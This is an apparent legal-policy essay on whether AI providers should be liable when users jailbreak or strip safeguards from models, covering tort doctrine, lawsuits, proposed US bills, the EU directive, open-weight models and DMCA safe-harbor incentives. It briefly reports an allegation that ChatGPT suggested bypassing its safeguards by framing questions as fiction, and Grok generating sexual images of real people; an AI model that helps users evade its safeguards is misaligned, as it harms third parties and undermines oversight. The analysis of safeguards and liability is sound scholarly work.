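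An AI provider usually doesn't know whether a crime followed a conversation, and the clinic's patients have no statement showing which model helped the thief. Strict liability could work for them somewhat as it does for bank customers if the provider's logs recorded the intrusion and somebody could match it to the loss. Without such a record, a right to a refund would do little for the patients and give the provider little reason to change its safeguards.

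## Deciding how far the user's wrongdoing excuses the provider

Suppose the clinic's patients obtain the provider's logs and link the intrusion to their losses. The provider can still argue that a criminal caused the harm and that it should not pay for his crime. This argument can defeat a negligence claim or a strict product liability claim, so it affects what providers spend on safeguards whichever standard a legislature chooses.

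### Crimes a careful provider would guard against

A foreseeable crime seldom counts as an intervening cause. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, if the likelihood of a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, the crime does not excuse the defendant. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway of a Washington apartment building. The landlord had let security decline while assaults and robberies there increased. Excusing the landlord because an intruder committed the attack would largely defeat the purpose of requiring landlords to protect tenants from intruders.

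The same reasoning applies to account monitoring, which providers use to catch people like the clinic's fraudster. If his crime excused a provider that failed to monitor him, no victim could enforce a duty to monitor.

The provider might reply that nobody could have predicted the user's particular series of harmless-looking requests, but courts usually require only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on harm caused by AI agents, Yao (2026) accepts that this approach can establish a duty of care but doubts that it can settle the harder problem of dividing fault when several parties' actions combine to cause harm.

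A judge can also end the case before a jury considers foreseeability, by ruling that the provider owed strangers no duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns sued gun makers for careless marketing and distribution. New York's highest court held that the makers owed the victims no duty, citing the large number of possible plaintiffs and the long chain of distributors, dealers and buyers between a maker and a shooter. It also found too little evidence that the makers could have prevented the shootings, and noted that a duty is more likely when the defendant controls the wrongdoer.

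The provider of a hosted model has much more control than a gun maker because it can refuse any of the fraudster's requests. But there are just as many possible plaintiffs, and a judge worried about that might limit the duty to weaknesses the provider already knew about. The clinic would then win if the provider had ignored three reports of the jailbreak. This rule would give providers a strong reason to fix reported weaknesses but little reason to look for others.

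### Knowingly helping a criminal

Victims who cannot establish a duty of care may claim instead that the provider helped the criminal, which is much harder to prove. Under the Restatement's main rule on assistance, a helper is liable only if they know that the other person is doing wrong and give substantial help or encouragement.

The Supreme Court applied similar principles in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal antiterrorism law. They alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding a wrong requires conscious and culpable participation in it, and that the platforms had treated the group much like any other user.

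*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) also ended in a unanimous ruling for the companies. Federal law protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, with an exception for makers that knowingly break gun laws. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers. The Court found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the makers had helped with, and that failing to police dealers was not enough.

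The three reports of the jailbreak would probably not satisfy this test either, because the provider would learn from them that a method existed but not that the fraudster was using it against the clinic. The victims would have a better claim if the provider had learned what he was doing and kept his account open. They could also distinguish *Taamneh*, where the platforms carried terrorists' messages, because the model wrote a plan for the clinic's own server. But if knowing assistance were the only ground for liability, a provider could reduce its risk by learning less about its users.

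Both decisions interpret federal statutes, so neither controls an ordinary negligence or product liability claim under state law. Yao also points to another part of the Restatement's rule, which covers someone who substantially assists a wrongful result while breaching an independent duty. Victims who can prove that the provider was careless toward them may therefore not have to prove that it knew about the crime.

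### Sharing the loss with a thief who cannot pay

A provider that loses on all these points may still owe only part of the damages. In many states, a jury divides responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm, including people the plaintiff cannot find. Under joint and several liability, the patients could still collect the whole loss from the provider. But many states have restricted that rule, and where each defendant owes only its own share, the patients cannot collect the share assigned to a fraudster they cannot find.

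How far the user's wrongdoing excuses the provider can matter as much as the choice between strict liability and negligence. In the example with three levels of safeguards, assume an enforcement rate of 0.5 and juries that assign 70 percent of responsibility to users. A strictly liable provider then expects to pay for only 15 percent of the harm. Its expected total cost is $15 million with None, $16 million with Basic and $27.25 million with Full, so it releases the model without safeguards. Negligence with Full as the due-care level gives the same result, because meeting that level costs $25 million, more than the $15 million the provider expects to pay in liability without safeguards.

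The American Law Institute recommends a different rule for these cases, under which a defendant that fails to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Louisiana's highest court reached a similar result in *Veazey v. Elmwood Plantation Associates* (1994). It refused to let a landlord shift part of the responsibility to a rapist, partly because reducing the landlord's liability would weaken its incentive to protect tenants. A statute on AI misuse should state whether the provider owes the user's share, because a strict standard does little if the provider pays only 30 percent of victims' proven losses.

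### Weak safeguards as a design defect

Victims can also sue under product liability, which can spare them from proving who at the company was careless. Courts use two main tests for a design defect. The consumer-expectations test treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test compares the design's dangers with its benefits. The Third Restatement adds that the plaintiff should normally identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk.

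California lets plaintiffs use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would greatly help the clinic's patients, because the provider has the information about its filters. California also lets bystanders sue, so the patients would not need to have used the model. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), its Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because bystanders cannot inspect the product or choose a safer one.

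An alternative design might be the same model with cheaper and more accurate filters, or with monitoring across a whole account. The patients would have to show that this design would probably have stopped the fraudster without refusing too many genuine security engineers. This is close to the calculation in a negligence case, so courts that require an alternative design would often reach the same result under both kinds of claim.

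Manufacturers must also design for some uses they don't intend. A federal appeals court held in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968) that a carmaker must consider how its cars protect people in collisions, because collisions are foreseeable even though they aren't an intended use. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), somebody pushed an entertainer who was wearing an oversized caricature mask, and the mask's weight injured his neck. Nevada's Supreme Court let the case continue, although the push may have been intentional, because a jury could find that kind of incident foreseeable.

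Courts have been less willing to hold a maker liable when its product worked as designed. In *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997), victims of a mass shooting on a New York commuter train sued the maker of bullets that expand inside the body. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the bullets had worked as intended. A jailbroken model differs because its provider designed it to refuse the request it answered. The safeguards are therefore evidence that a safer version was possible, but not that the safeguards should have worked every time.

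### Jailbreaks that the provider tests for

Providers have difficulty claiming that jailbreaks are unforeseeable, because they employ people to find them, publish the results and, like Anthropic, offer prizes to outsiders who find them. Foreseeing jailbreaks in general should be enough to establish foreseeability, even if the provider did not foresee the particular method used. The method's novelty matters more to whether the design was defective, because no alternative design protects against a method that nobody could have anticipated.

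A provider may also point out that its terms of service prohibit jailbreaks. But the clinic's patients never agreed to those terms, and jailbreaks are no less predictable because of the ban, which suggests that the provider expected some users to try them.

Courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable manufacturer should have known, so a provider cannot protect itself by testing less. After years of published jailbreaks, even a provider that ran no tests should have foreseen them.

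Foreseeability therefore does little to separate good providers from bad ones. Because testers can break even good systems, a rule that treated every jailbreak as proof of a defect would make providers strictly liable for all misuse. To keep the defect test meaningful, courts would have to consider the attacker's skill and time, as in a negligence case, and ask whether a known improvement would have stopped the attack.

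### What the lawsuits have settled

In the Florida suit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed the design of the company's chatbots for her teenage son's death. The court let the product liability claim proceed (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, writes that the court "resolved the question cleanly as a design defect." That overstates the 2025 order, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

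In its November 2025 answer to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI attributed the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. It said that he had broken terms that require parental consent for minors and prohibit users from bypassing safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family says that ChatGPT itself suggested how to get around the safeguards, by presenting his questions as material for a story. An answer sets out the defendant's arguments, so it does not show that a court accepts them.

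Even if the defense succeeds in *Raine*, it would be of little help to a provider in the clinic case, where the thief was the only user who broke the rules.

The suits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, concern third parties more directly. Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok kept producing such images of her after she complained. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue there. In March, three Tennessee teenagers filed a proposed class action in California over sexual images of them that someone had made with xAI's technology.

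These plaintiffs have two advantages over the clinic's patients. The model itself produced the harmful image, so there are fewer steps between its answer and the injury, and many of the users needed no jailbreak. St. Clair also says she warned the company. But xAI's countersuit shows that a company may be able to use its contract against victims who are also customers, even when another user caused the harm.

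States can avoid part of the causation problem by suing under consumer protection laws. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring stronger protections. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values.

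Most of the states' allegations concern harm to users, especially children. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states also allege ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings, whose victims would be strangers. OpenAI says that no system can be perfect and that it has built age-specific protections and parental controls. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of other suits.

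A state that proves OpenAI misled consumers may win penalties without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular killing. The threat is serious, since the suits followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But OpenAI could avoid further penalties for misleading statements by promising less instead of improving its safeguards. The court orders the states seek would affect safeguards more directly, if judges can specify what to change.

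### Proposals before Congress and the states

Several proposed laws would replace this uncertainty, but they differ widely in how they treat the user's crime. The broadest is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and give people a federal right to sue their developers. Even if it had taken all possible care, a developer would be liable for a system in a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner."

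The bill defines harm to include financial injury, so it would help the clinic's patients where state tort law often does not. The software firm would also have some protection, because a court would have to dismiss a business that merely deployed the model, as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the firm could owe what the developer would have owed. That would give small firms a reason to buy from providers that can pay.

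The bill's drafting leaves gaps, however. A plaintiff who claims that the developer designed the system carelessly must prove a reasonable alternative design, unless the system's design is "manifestly unreasonable." Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not expressly define that phrase. The bill also gives no comparable test for the strict liability claim over a "defective condition." Depending on how courts filled that gap, the claim could cover every successful jailbreak or only those that a better design would have stopped.

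The strict liability claim also depends on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution." A provider that ignored three reports of a jailbreak after launch could argue that the model was not defective when it first sold access. Victims would reply that the provider distributes a hosted model again with each request. Congress could settle this by stating that the duty continues while the developer controls the system.

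When both the developer and a deployer contribute to the harm, each is jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." The bill's definition of a deployer includes a person who uses a system for his own purposes, so it covers the fraudster. That wording could therefore limit the provider's liability to its own share of the harm. In the earlier example, a 30 percent share was small enough to make None the provider's cheapest choice.

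According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. Liability for past conduct would compensate victims, but it could have improved past safeguards only to the extent that providers expected such a law. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

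The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026 alongside the ARCH Act, deals more directly with jailbreaks. It classifies frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A court deciding whether a model is defective would have to consider whether its safeguards were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention, jailbreaking, prompt injection," and the removal of safety training. It would also consider testing before release, monitoring, and how the developer investigated reports of harm.

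Under the bill, the ignored reports would clearly count. The developer would have to keep its test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against it if relevant records were missing. A developer that fell short of the bill's practices could not defeat a claim just by showing that it had followed the state of the art. That could push a provider beyond industry custom, although words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" would leave juries to decide much of the standard.

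*Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the Institute's explanation of the bill, says that liability falls only on frontier developers, not on startups or ordinary software companies. But the bill also makes distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if their acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm. The clinic's software firm, which did not check the fraudster's identity, could therefore have to pay the full damages and then seek the provider's share from the provider. A legislature that wants only frontier developers to be liable would have to rewrite that clause. The bill also keeps existing state rules on financial loss, so the patients might recover nothing.

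Trahan's CLAIM Act, the House draft of October 7, 2026, would make it easier to sue. It would also hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026). Targeted News Service's *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable* (2026) reports that Trahan presents the draft as a response to harm caused by developers' agents. That description fits an agent that breaks into a system by itself better than one that a criminal tricks into helping. If the final bill is to cover misuse, it should state whether the user's intent defeats a claim against the developer.

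The White House has favored the opposite approach. In *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 20, it asks Congress to override some state AI laws. According to the text Fox News quoted, states should not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models."

The effect of that sentence depends on how a court would read it. On a narrow reading, a state could not fine a provider merely because a criminal had used its model, but victims could still sue over the provider's own careless design. On a broad reading, victims could not sue the provider if the harm involved a user's crime. Providers would then have little legal reason to spend money on preventing misuse, as in the example where the law never made the provider pay.

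Tran expects the uncertainty to affect state legislatures before it affects courts. The framework lets states keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. A narrow requirement, such as a crisis protocol for companion chatbots, would probably survive. Continuous monitoring and safeguards that adapt to users' behavior are the most likely to catch someone like the clinic's fraudster, but a duty to provide either would be easier to attack as punishing providers for what users do.

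Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Eastland that the law is still unsettled on whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. Relying on existing law while overriding state claims over third-party crimes would remove much of the liability that Bessent praised.

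The November election may change which proposal matters most. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers, plan to include company liability in their AI legislation. President Trump could veto the legislation.

### The European directive

The European Union has already decided several of these questions in its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

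A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. Under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances." A provider could argue that a criminal's jailbreak is unreasonable by definition. Victims could answer that the public is entitled to expect protection against known attacks, and that a product's vulnerability to hacking can be a defect under the directive. No European court has yet decided between these readings.

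If the model is defective, the user's crime does little to excuse the provider. The directive does not let a manufacturer reduce its liability because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer can seek a contribution from the wrongdoer, but it bears the risk that he has disappeared or cannot pay. This avoids the problem of a provider owing only a share of the loss, such as 30 percent.

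The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

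Manufacturers keep a state-of-the-art defense, though member states may restrict it. They escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. A provider could use this defense for a completely new kind of attack, but not for a jailbreak that researchers had published. It also cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after release if it controlled the model and failed to supply a necessary safety update.

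These rules would do little for the victims in the clinic case, because the directive compensates individuals mainly for death, injury, damaged private property and destroyed or corrupted personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses or property that a business uses only for its work. The patients could not recover their stolen money, and the clinic could not recover anything. A patient injured because the intrusion disabled a machine could sue, possibly against both the software firm and the provider whose model was a component of its product. The directive may therefore strengthen the incentive to prevent physical harm while leaving the incentive to prevent fraud almost unchanged.

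The table compares the directive with the two most detailed American proposals.

| Question | AI LEAD Act | Institute's model bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are purely financial losses covered? | Yes | Depends on state law | No |
| Does failing to repair a reported weakness count? | Unclear | Yes | Yes, while the provider controls the model |
| Can the provider's bill shrink because the user committed a crime? | Possibly | Victims can collect everything from one defendant | No |

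### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case because a user can remove the safeguards instead of getting around them. Product liability law has long dealt with customers who alter machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety guard of a plastic-molding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. The manufacturer had known that the employer was altering its machines, but New York's highest court excused it. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users against removing a guard. New Jersey, by contrast, lets plaintiffs sue over alterations that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

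The New York rule makes more sense for factories than for AI models. An employer that removes a machine's safety guard is easy to identify, and making it pay for injuries can lead it to leave the guard in place. With an open-weight model, one anonymous person can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy for anyone to use. Suing that person would seldom work, and a warning not to remove the safeguards would not deter someone intent on committing a crime.

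Both American product liability texts reject the New York approach. Under AI LEAD, a change does not count as a "substantial modification" if the developer reasonably anticipated it. The Institute's model bill also denies the excuse for changes the developer knew or should have known its release would enable, and it requires the developer to prove that an exception applies. Since providers know that users can remove refusal training from open models, they could rarely use either exception for that change.

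The European directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that publishes a model for research may escape liability. A company that sells a product built on that model may still be liable for defects in the product.

Rejecting the alteration defense does not show that the model was defective. The victims may need to identify a safer design, and that design can't rely on monitoring once the model runs on somebody else's computer. The provider could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering out material about biological threats made models resist up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information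 that a user supplied. AI LEAD's definition of design includes the choice of training data, so a court could consider this alternative. The skills the clinic's fraudster needed would be much harder to filter out because they overlap with ordinary programming.

For many abilities, the only effective alternative is not to publish the model. A developer might earn $5 million from publishing a model that would bring other people $60 million in gains and add $30 million of harm from misuse beyond what attackers could do with other open models. Publishing would benefit society by $35 million, but a developer that expected to pay for all the harm would lose $25 million and would keep the model private. A negligence rule could lead to the right decision if the court counted the benefits to outsiders. If the added harm were $80 million, publishing would cost society $15 million, but a developer with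 no liability would still publish to earn the $5 million.

For open-weight models, the ARCH Act limits this exposure by holding the developer responsible for foreseeable harm for five years. The developer can estimate that risk and perhaps insure against it. Five years should also cover most of the additional harm from publishing, because a model's advantage over other open models usually disappears well before then. If Jack Clark is right about how quickly open models catch up, an attacker in the sixth year will have plenty of newer alternatives. The drawback is that victims of a later catastrophe would have to rely on other laws.

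Foreign developers present another difficulty because American courts may not be able to reach them. AI LEAD would bar them from offering a system in the United States until they appoint an American agent who can receive lawsuits. People could still download a Chinese model, but an American company that built a product on it could owe damages in place of a developer the court could not reach. Companies would then have a reason to check the safety of foreign open models before using them. If a criminal ran the model on his own computer, there would be no such company to sue.

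### Evidence from medical devices

No study has measured how product liability affects jailbreak resistance. The best evidence on how liability affects innovation comes from medical devices. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened after patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon inside them. The implant's small manufacturer had gone bankrupt, while DuPont had sold only a few cents' worth of material for each device. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. It and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

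Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical technologies before and after the suits. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to the other technologies. They found no significant effect on the suppliers' patenting of new polymers, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the market for those materials. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects many suppliers of implant materials from such suits.

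Their study of radiation devices found the opposite effect on innovation. In 2009, news reports revealed that CT scanners at a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients about eight times the normal dose of radiation. Galasso and Luo compared radiation-based diagnostic devices with other medical devices before and after the reports. Makers of the radiation devices filed more patents and released more new products, and the growth came largely from technologies that reduced the dose. Because the event changed how hospitals and patients saw the risk but did not change the liability rule, the study is better evidence that manufacturers respond to pressure for safety than that lawsuits create that pressure.

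A 1993 study of American manufacturing industries by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore offers a way to reconcile these findings. They found that higher liability costs went with more product innovation when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high.

Like the scanner makers, a model provider controls the design and can sell a safer version. But it resembles DuPont when it supplies a small customer in a risky field. If a security company for hospitals pays a provider $50,000 a year and exposes it to a possible $20 million judgment, the provider may end the contract instead of developing safeguards for that company's work. Dropping such customers would lower the provider's liability but could leave clinics with weaker defenses against fraud.

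## What copyright's safe harbor did to platforms' behavior

In 1998, Congress gave internet companies a safe harbor from damages for their users' copyright infringement, provided the companies meet certain conditions. These rules are in Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). After 28 years, there is good evidence of what each condition led companies to do.

### What a company must do to qualify

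The safe harbor covers carrying data (as internet access providers do), storing it temporarily to speed up delivery, hosting what users post, and linking to material elsewhere (as search engines do). To qualify, a company doing any of these must adopt and "reasonably implement" a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. It must also accommodate standard technical measures, which are tools that copyright owners and internet companies have agreed on for identifying or protecting copyrighted works.

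Hosts and search engines must also promptly remove material, or links to it, when a copyright owner notifies them of infringement or they learn of it in another way. They must not profit directly from infringement that they have the right and ability to control. Access providers have nothing to remove, because the infringement has already happened by the time anyone tells them about it (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

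A company does not have to monitor its service to keep the safe harbor's protection. A company that fails to meet the conditions can still argue that it did not infringe, because section 512 creates a defense and leaves the rules of liability to the courts.

Companies want the defense because copyright damages can be enormous. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the range as $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 for willful infringement. Unlike the clinic's patients, copyright owners can collect these damages without proving their losses.

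### Removing material on request

To have a video removed, a copyright owner sends the host a signed notice that identifies the work and the video's location and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The host removes the video and tells the user who posted it. The user can send a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host must then restore the video 10 to 14 business days later unless the owner sues. The sender of the original notice risks less, because only the claim to represent the owner is made under penalty of perjury.

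A host that follows this procedure in good faith owes the user nothing for a mistaken removal, so it has little reason to question a notice. Suppose a host would earn $2 from keeping a video online, but would owe the minimum of $750 if it ignored a valid notice. Keeping the video pays only if the chance that the notice is valid is below 2/750, or about 0.27 percent, so even a host that was 99 percent sure the notice was wrong would do better to remove the video.

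In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined how the system worked. They interviewed internet companies and senders of notices, and checked a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million in a public archive. About 4 percent of the sampled requests pointed to material that clearly did not match the work the sender identified, which implies about 4.5 million such requests in the archive. About 28 percent raised clear questions about their validity, such as whether the use was lawful, though they were not necessarily wrong. Nearly all the sampled requests went to Google's search engine, so smaller companies may receive a different mix.

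Software sent most of these requests, and some large companies also automated their removals. Others still had employees read each notice, but some told the researchers that they removed material despite doubts because they feared losing the safe harbor. Users rarely sent counter-notices. The number of notices has kept growing, and Corwin (2026) writes that it is now in the billions.

A 2004 Dutch experiment tested hosts more directly, under a similar European rule. Sjoera Nas of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted an 1871 text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers. Nas then complained to each from a free email account, pretending to represent the copyright owner. Seven providers removed the text.

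American law forbids knowingly false takedown notices, but the rule is weak. In 2007 Universal Music sent YouTube a notice about a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, and the child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, sued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful before they send a notice, but that a sincere belief that it is unlawful is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after YouTube removed the video.

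### What a host is better off not knowing

In March 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over clips from its programs. The evidence included emails from 2005 in which one of YouTube's founders argued for leaving up a CNN clip, since the worst that would happen was a lawyer's letter a couple of weeks later, and YouTube could remove the clip then. YouTube's employees had also estimated that 75 to 80 percent of all streams contained copyrighted material.

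The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled in 2012 that a host does not lose its protection because of this kind of general awareness; the host must know about particular infringing items. It has "actual knowledge" if it knows that a specific clip infringes, and "red flag" knowledge if it knows facts that would make a specific clip's infringement obvious to a reasonable person. Any broader duty would have forced hosts to search for infringement, which section 512 exempts them from doing. The appeals court sent the case back, the trial judge ruled for YouTube again, and the parties settled in 2014.

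Under this rule, a host can lose money by reviewing uploads. Suppose it pays a reviewer $500 to watch a thousand clips, and the reviewer finds 300 that clearly infringe. The host must remove them or risk losing protection for them, and at $2 a clip it gives up $600 in revenue. If nobody had watched the clips, it could have kept the $1,100 until the notices arrived.

Courts treat a host that deliberately avoids confirming a specific infringement as if it knew about it. They disagree about how much ordinary review of posts endangers a host's protection. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit revived a photo agency's suit against the blogging site LiveJournal, partly because moderators of a celebrity gossip forum had reviewed posts before they appeared. A forum that published everything automatically would have been safer. The Second Circuit has been more lenient. As Judge Leval (2025) recounts in a later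 opinion in the case, it found for the video site Vimeo under the safe harbor even though Vimeo's employees had handled some of the videos at issue.

The Copyright Office, which advises Congress, argued in a 2020 report on section 512 that the courts had "set too high a bar" for red flag knowledge, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, and had left that part of the statute with almost no effect. The Office called the whole system unbalanced but recommended no wholesale changes. The report drew on thousands of written comments and nine empirical studies, though another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), thought that its reading of Congress's intentions favored copyright owners.

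### A termination policy on paper

Section 512 does not define a repeat infringer or specify when a company should close an account, so Cox Communications, an internet access provider with about six million subscribers, wrote its own thirteen-strike policy. The policy began with polite requests and ended with possible termination. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), a suit by a music company, the evidence showed that Cox had deleted every notice from BMG's agent without reading it. For years it had also closed some accounts and soon reopened them. A manager explained in an email that restarting the warnings would let Cox collect a few extra weeks of payments.

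The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and had therefore lost the safe harbor. The same year, the Ninth Circuit protected Motherless, a pornographic video site that one man ran with almost no help. He had no written policy, but by his own estimate he had closed between 1,320 and 1,980 accounts for infringement. Both courts looked at what the company did, which gives companies a better incentive than looking at their documents would. But a small company has more trouble proving what it did without documents, and the Copyright Office suggested that Congress consider requiring a clear, public policy (*US Copyright Office Issues Long Awaited Report on the DMCA Safe Harbors*).

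Cox was reluctant to close accounts because an access provider loses years of monthly fees with each one, whereas a host loses very little by removing one video. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices. Ochoa recounts that Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement in those years, about one for every 5,100 notices, and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment.

Record labels sued the internet provider Cox, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping others to infringe, but ordered a new trial on damages. It rejected the jury's finding of vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. Cox charged a flat fee, so it earned nothing extra when customers pirated music.

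### What the Supreme Court left of the incentive

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a company is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways, by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or that the service was "tailored to infringement" and had no other significant use. Neither was true of Cox, which was not liable merely for continuing to serve particular customers it knew were infringing.

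Sony had argued that the safe harbor would be pointless if access providers could never be liable for keeping repeat infringers as customers. The Court answered that the DMCA only creates defenses. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule made the safe harbor obsolete. She wrote that access providers no longer face "any realistic probability" of this kind of liability, whatever they know or do.

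Cox did not meet the safe harbor's conditions and still owed nothing. An access provider that expects no liability outside the safe harbor has little reason to spend money qualifying for it. The labels have already dropped their repeat-infringer cases against other access providers, and RCN says it is fighting the last such case (Van der Sar, in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*).

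Commentators disagree about whether this is a problem. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, think the Court reached the right result for access providers, which they compare to power and telephone companies. They argue that Congress meant the safe harbor to protect companies while courts worked out the rules of liability, so clearer rules do not undermine it. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, adds that the decision did not tell access providers to ignore infringement. That is true, but the decision removed most of their legal reason to act on it.

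Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, told senators in May that the Cox v. Sony ruling left "a bit of a hole in the law" (Donaldson, 2026, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*). Her written testimony (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026) asked Congress to let courts order access providers to block foreign piracy sites without deciding whether the providers were liable. Such orders could get a provider to act when damages could not, but they would not reward it for preventing piracy before a court became involved.

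Hosts still have reasons to qualify for the safe harbor. They may be liable for direct infringement, because they store and display the copies themselves, or for vicarious infringement, and neither depends on intent. Ochoa therefore expects hosts to keep their takedown procedures. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, decided six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let a photographer's claims proceed because Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about 111 photographs. Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, doubts that the ruling would survive an appeal and points to a June decision that rejected a similar argument against YouTube.

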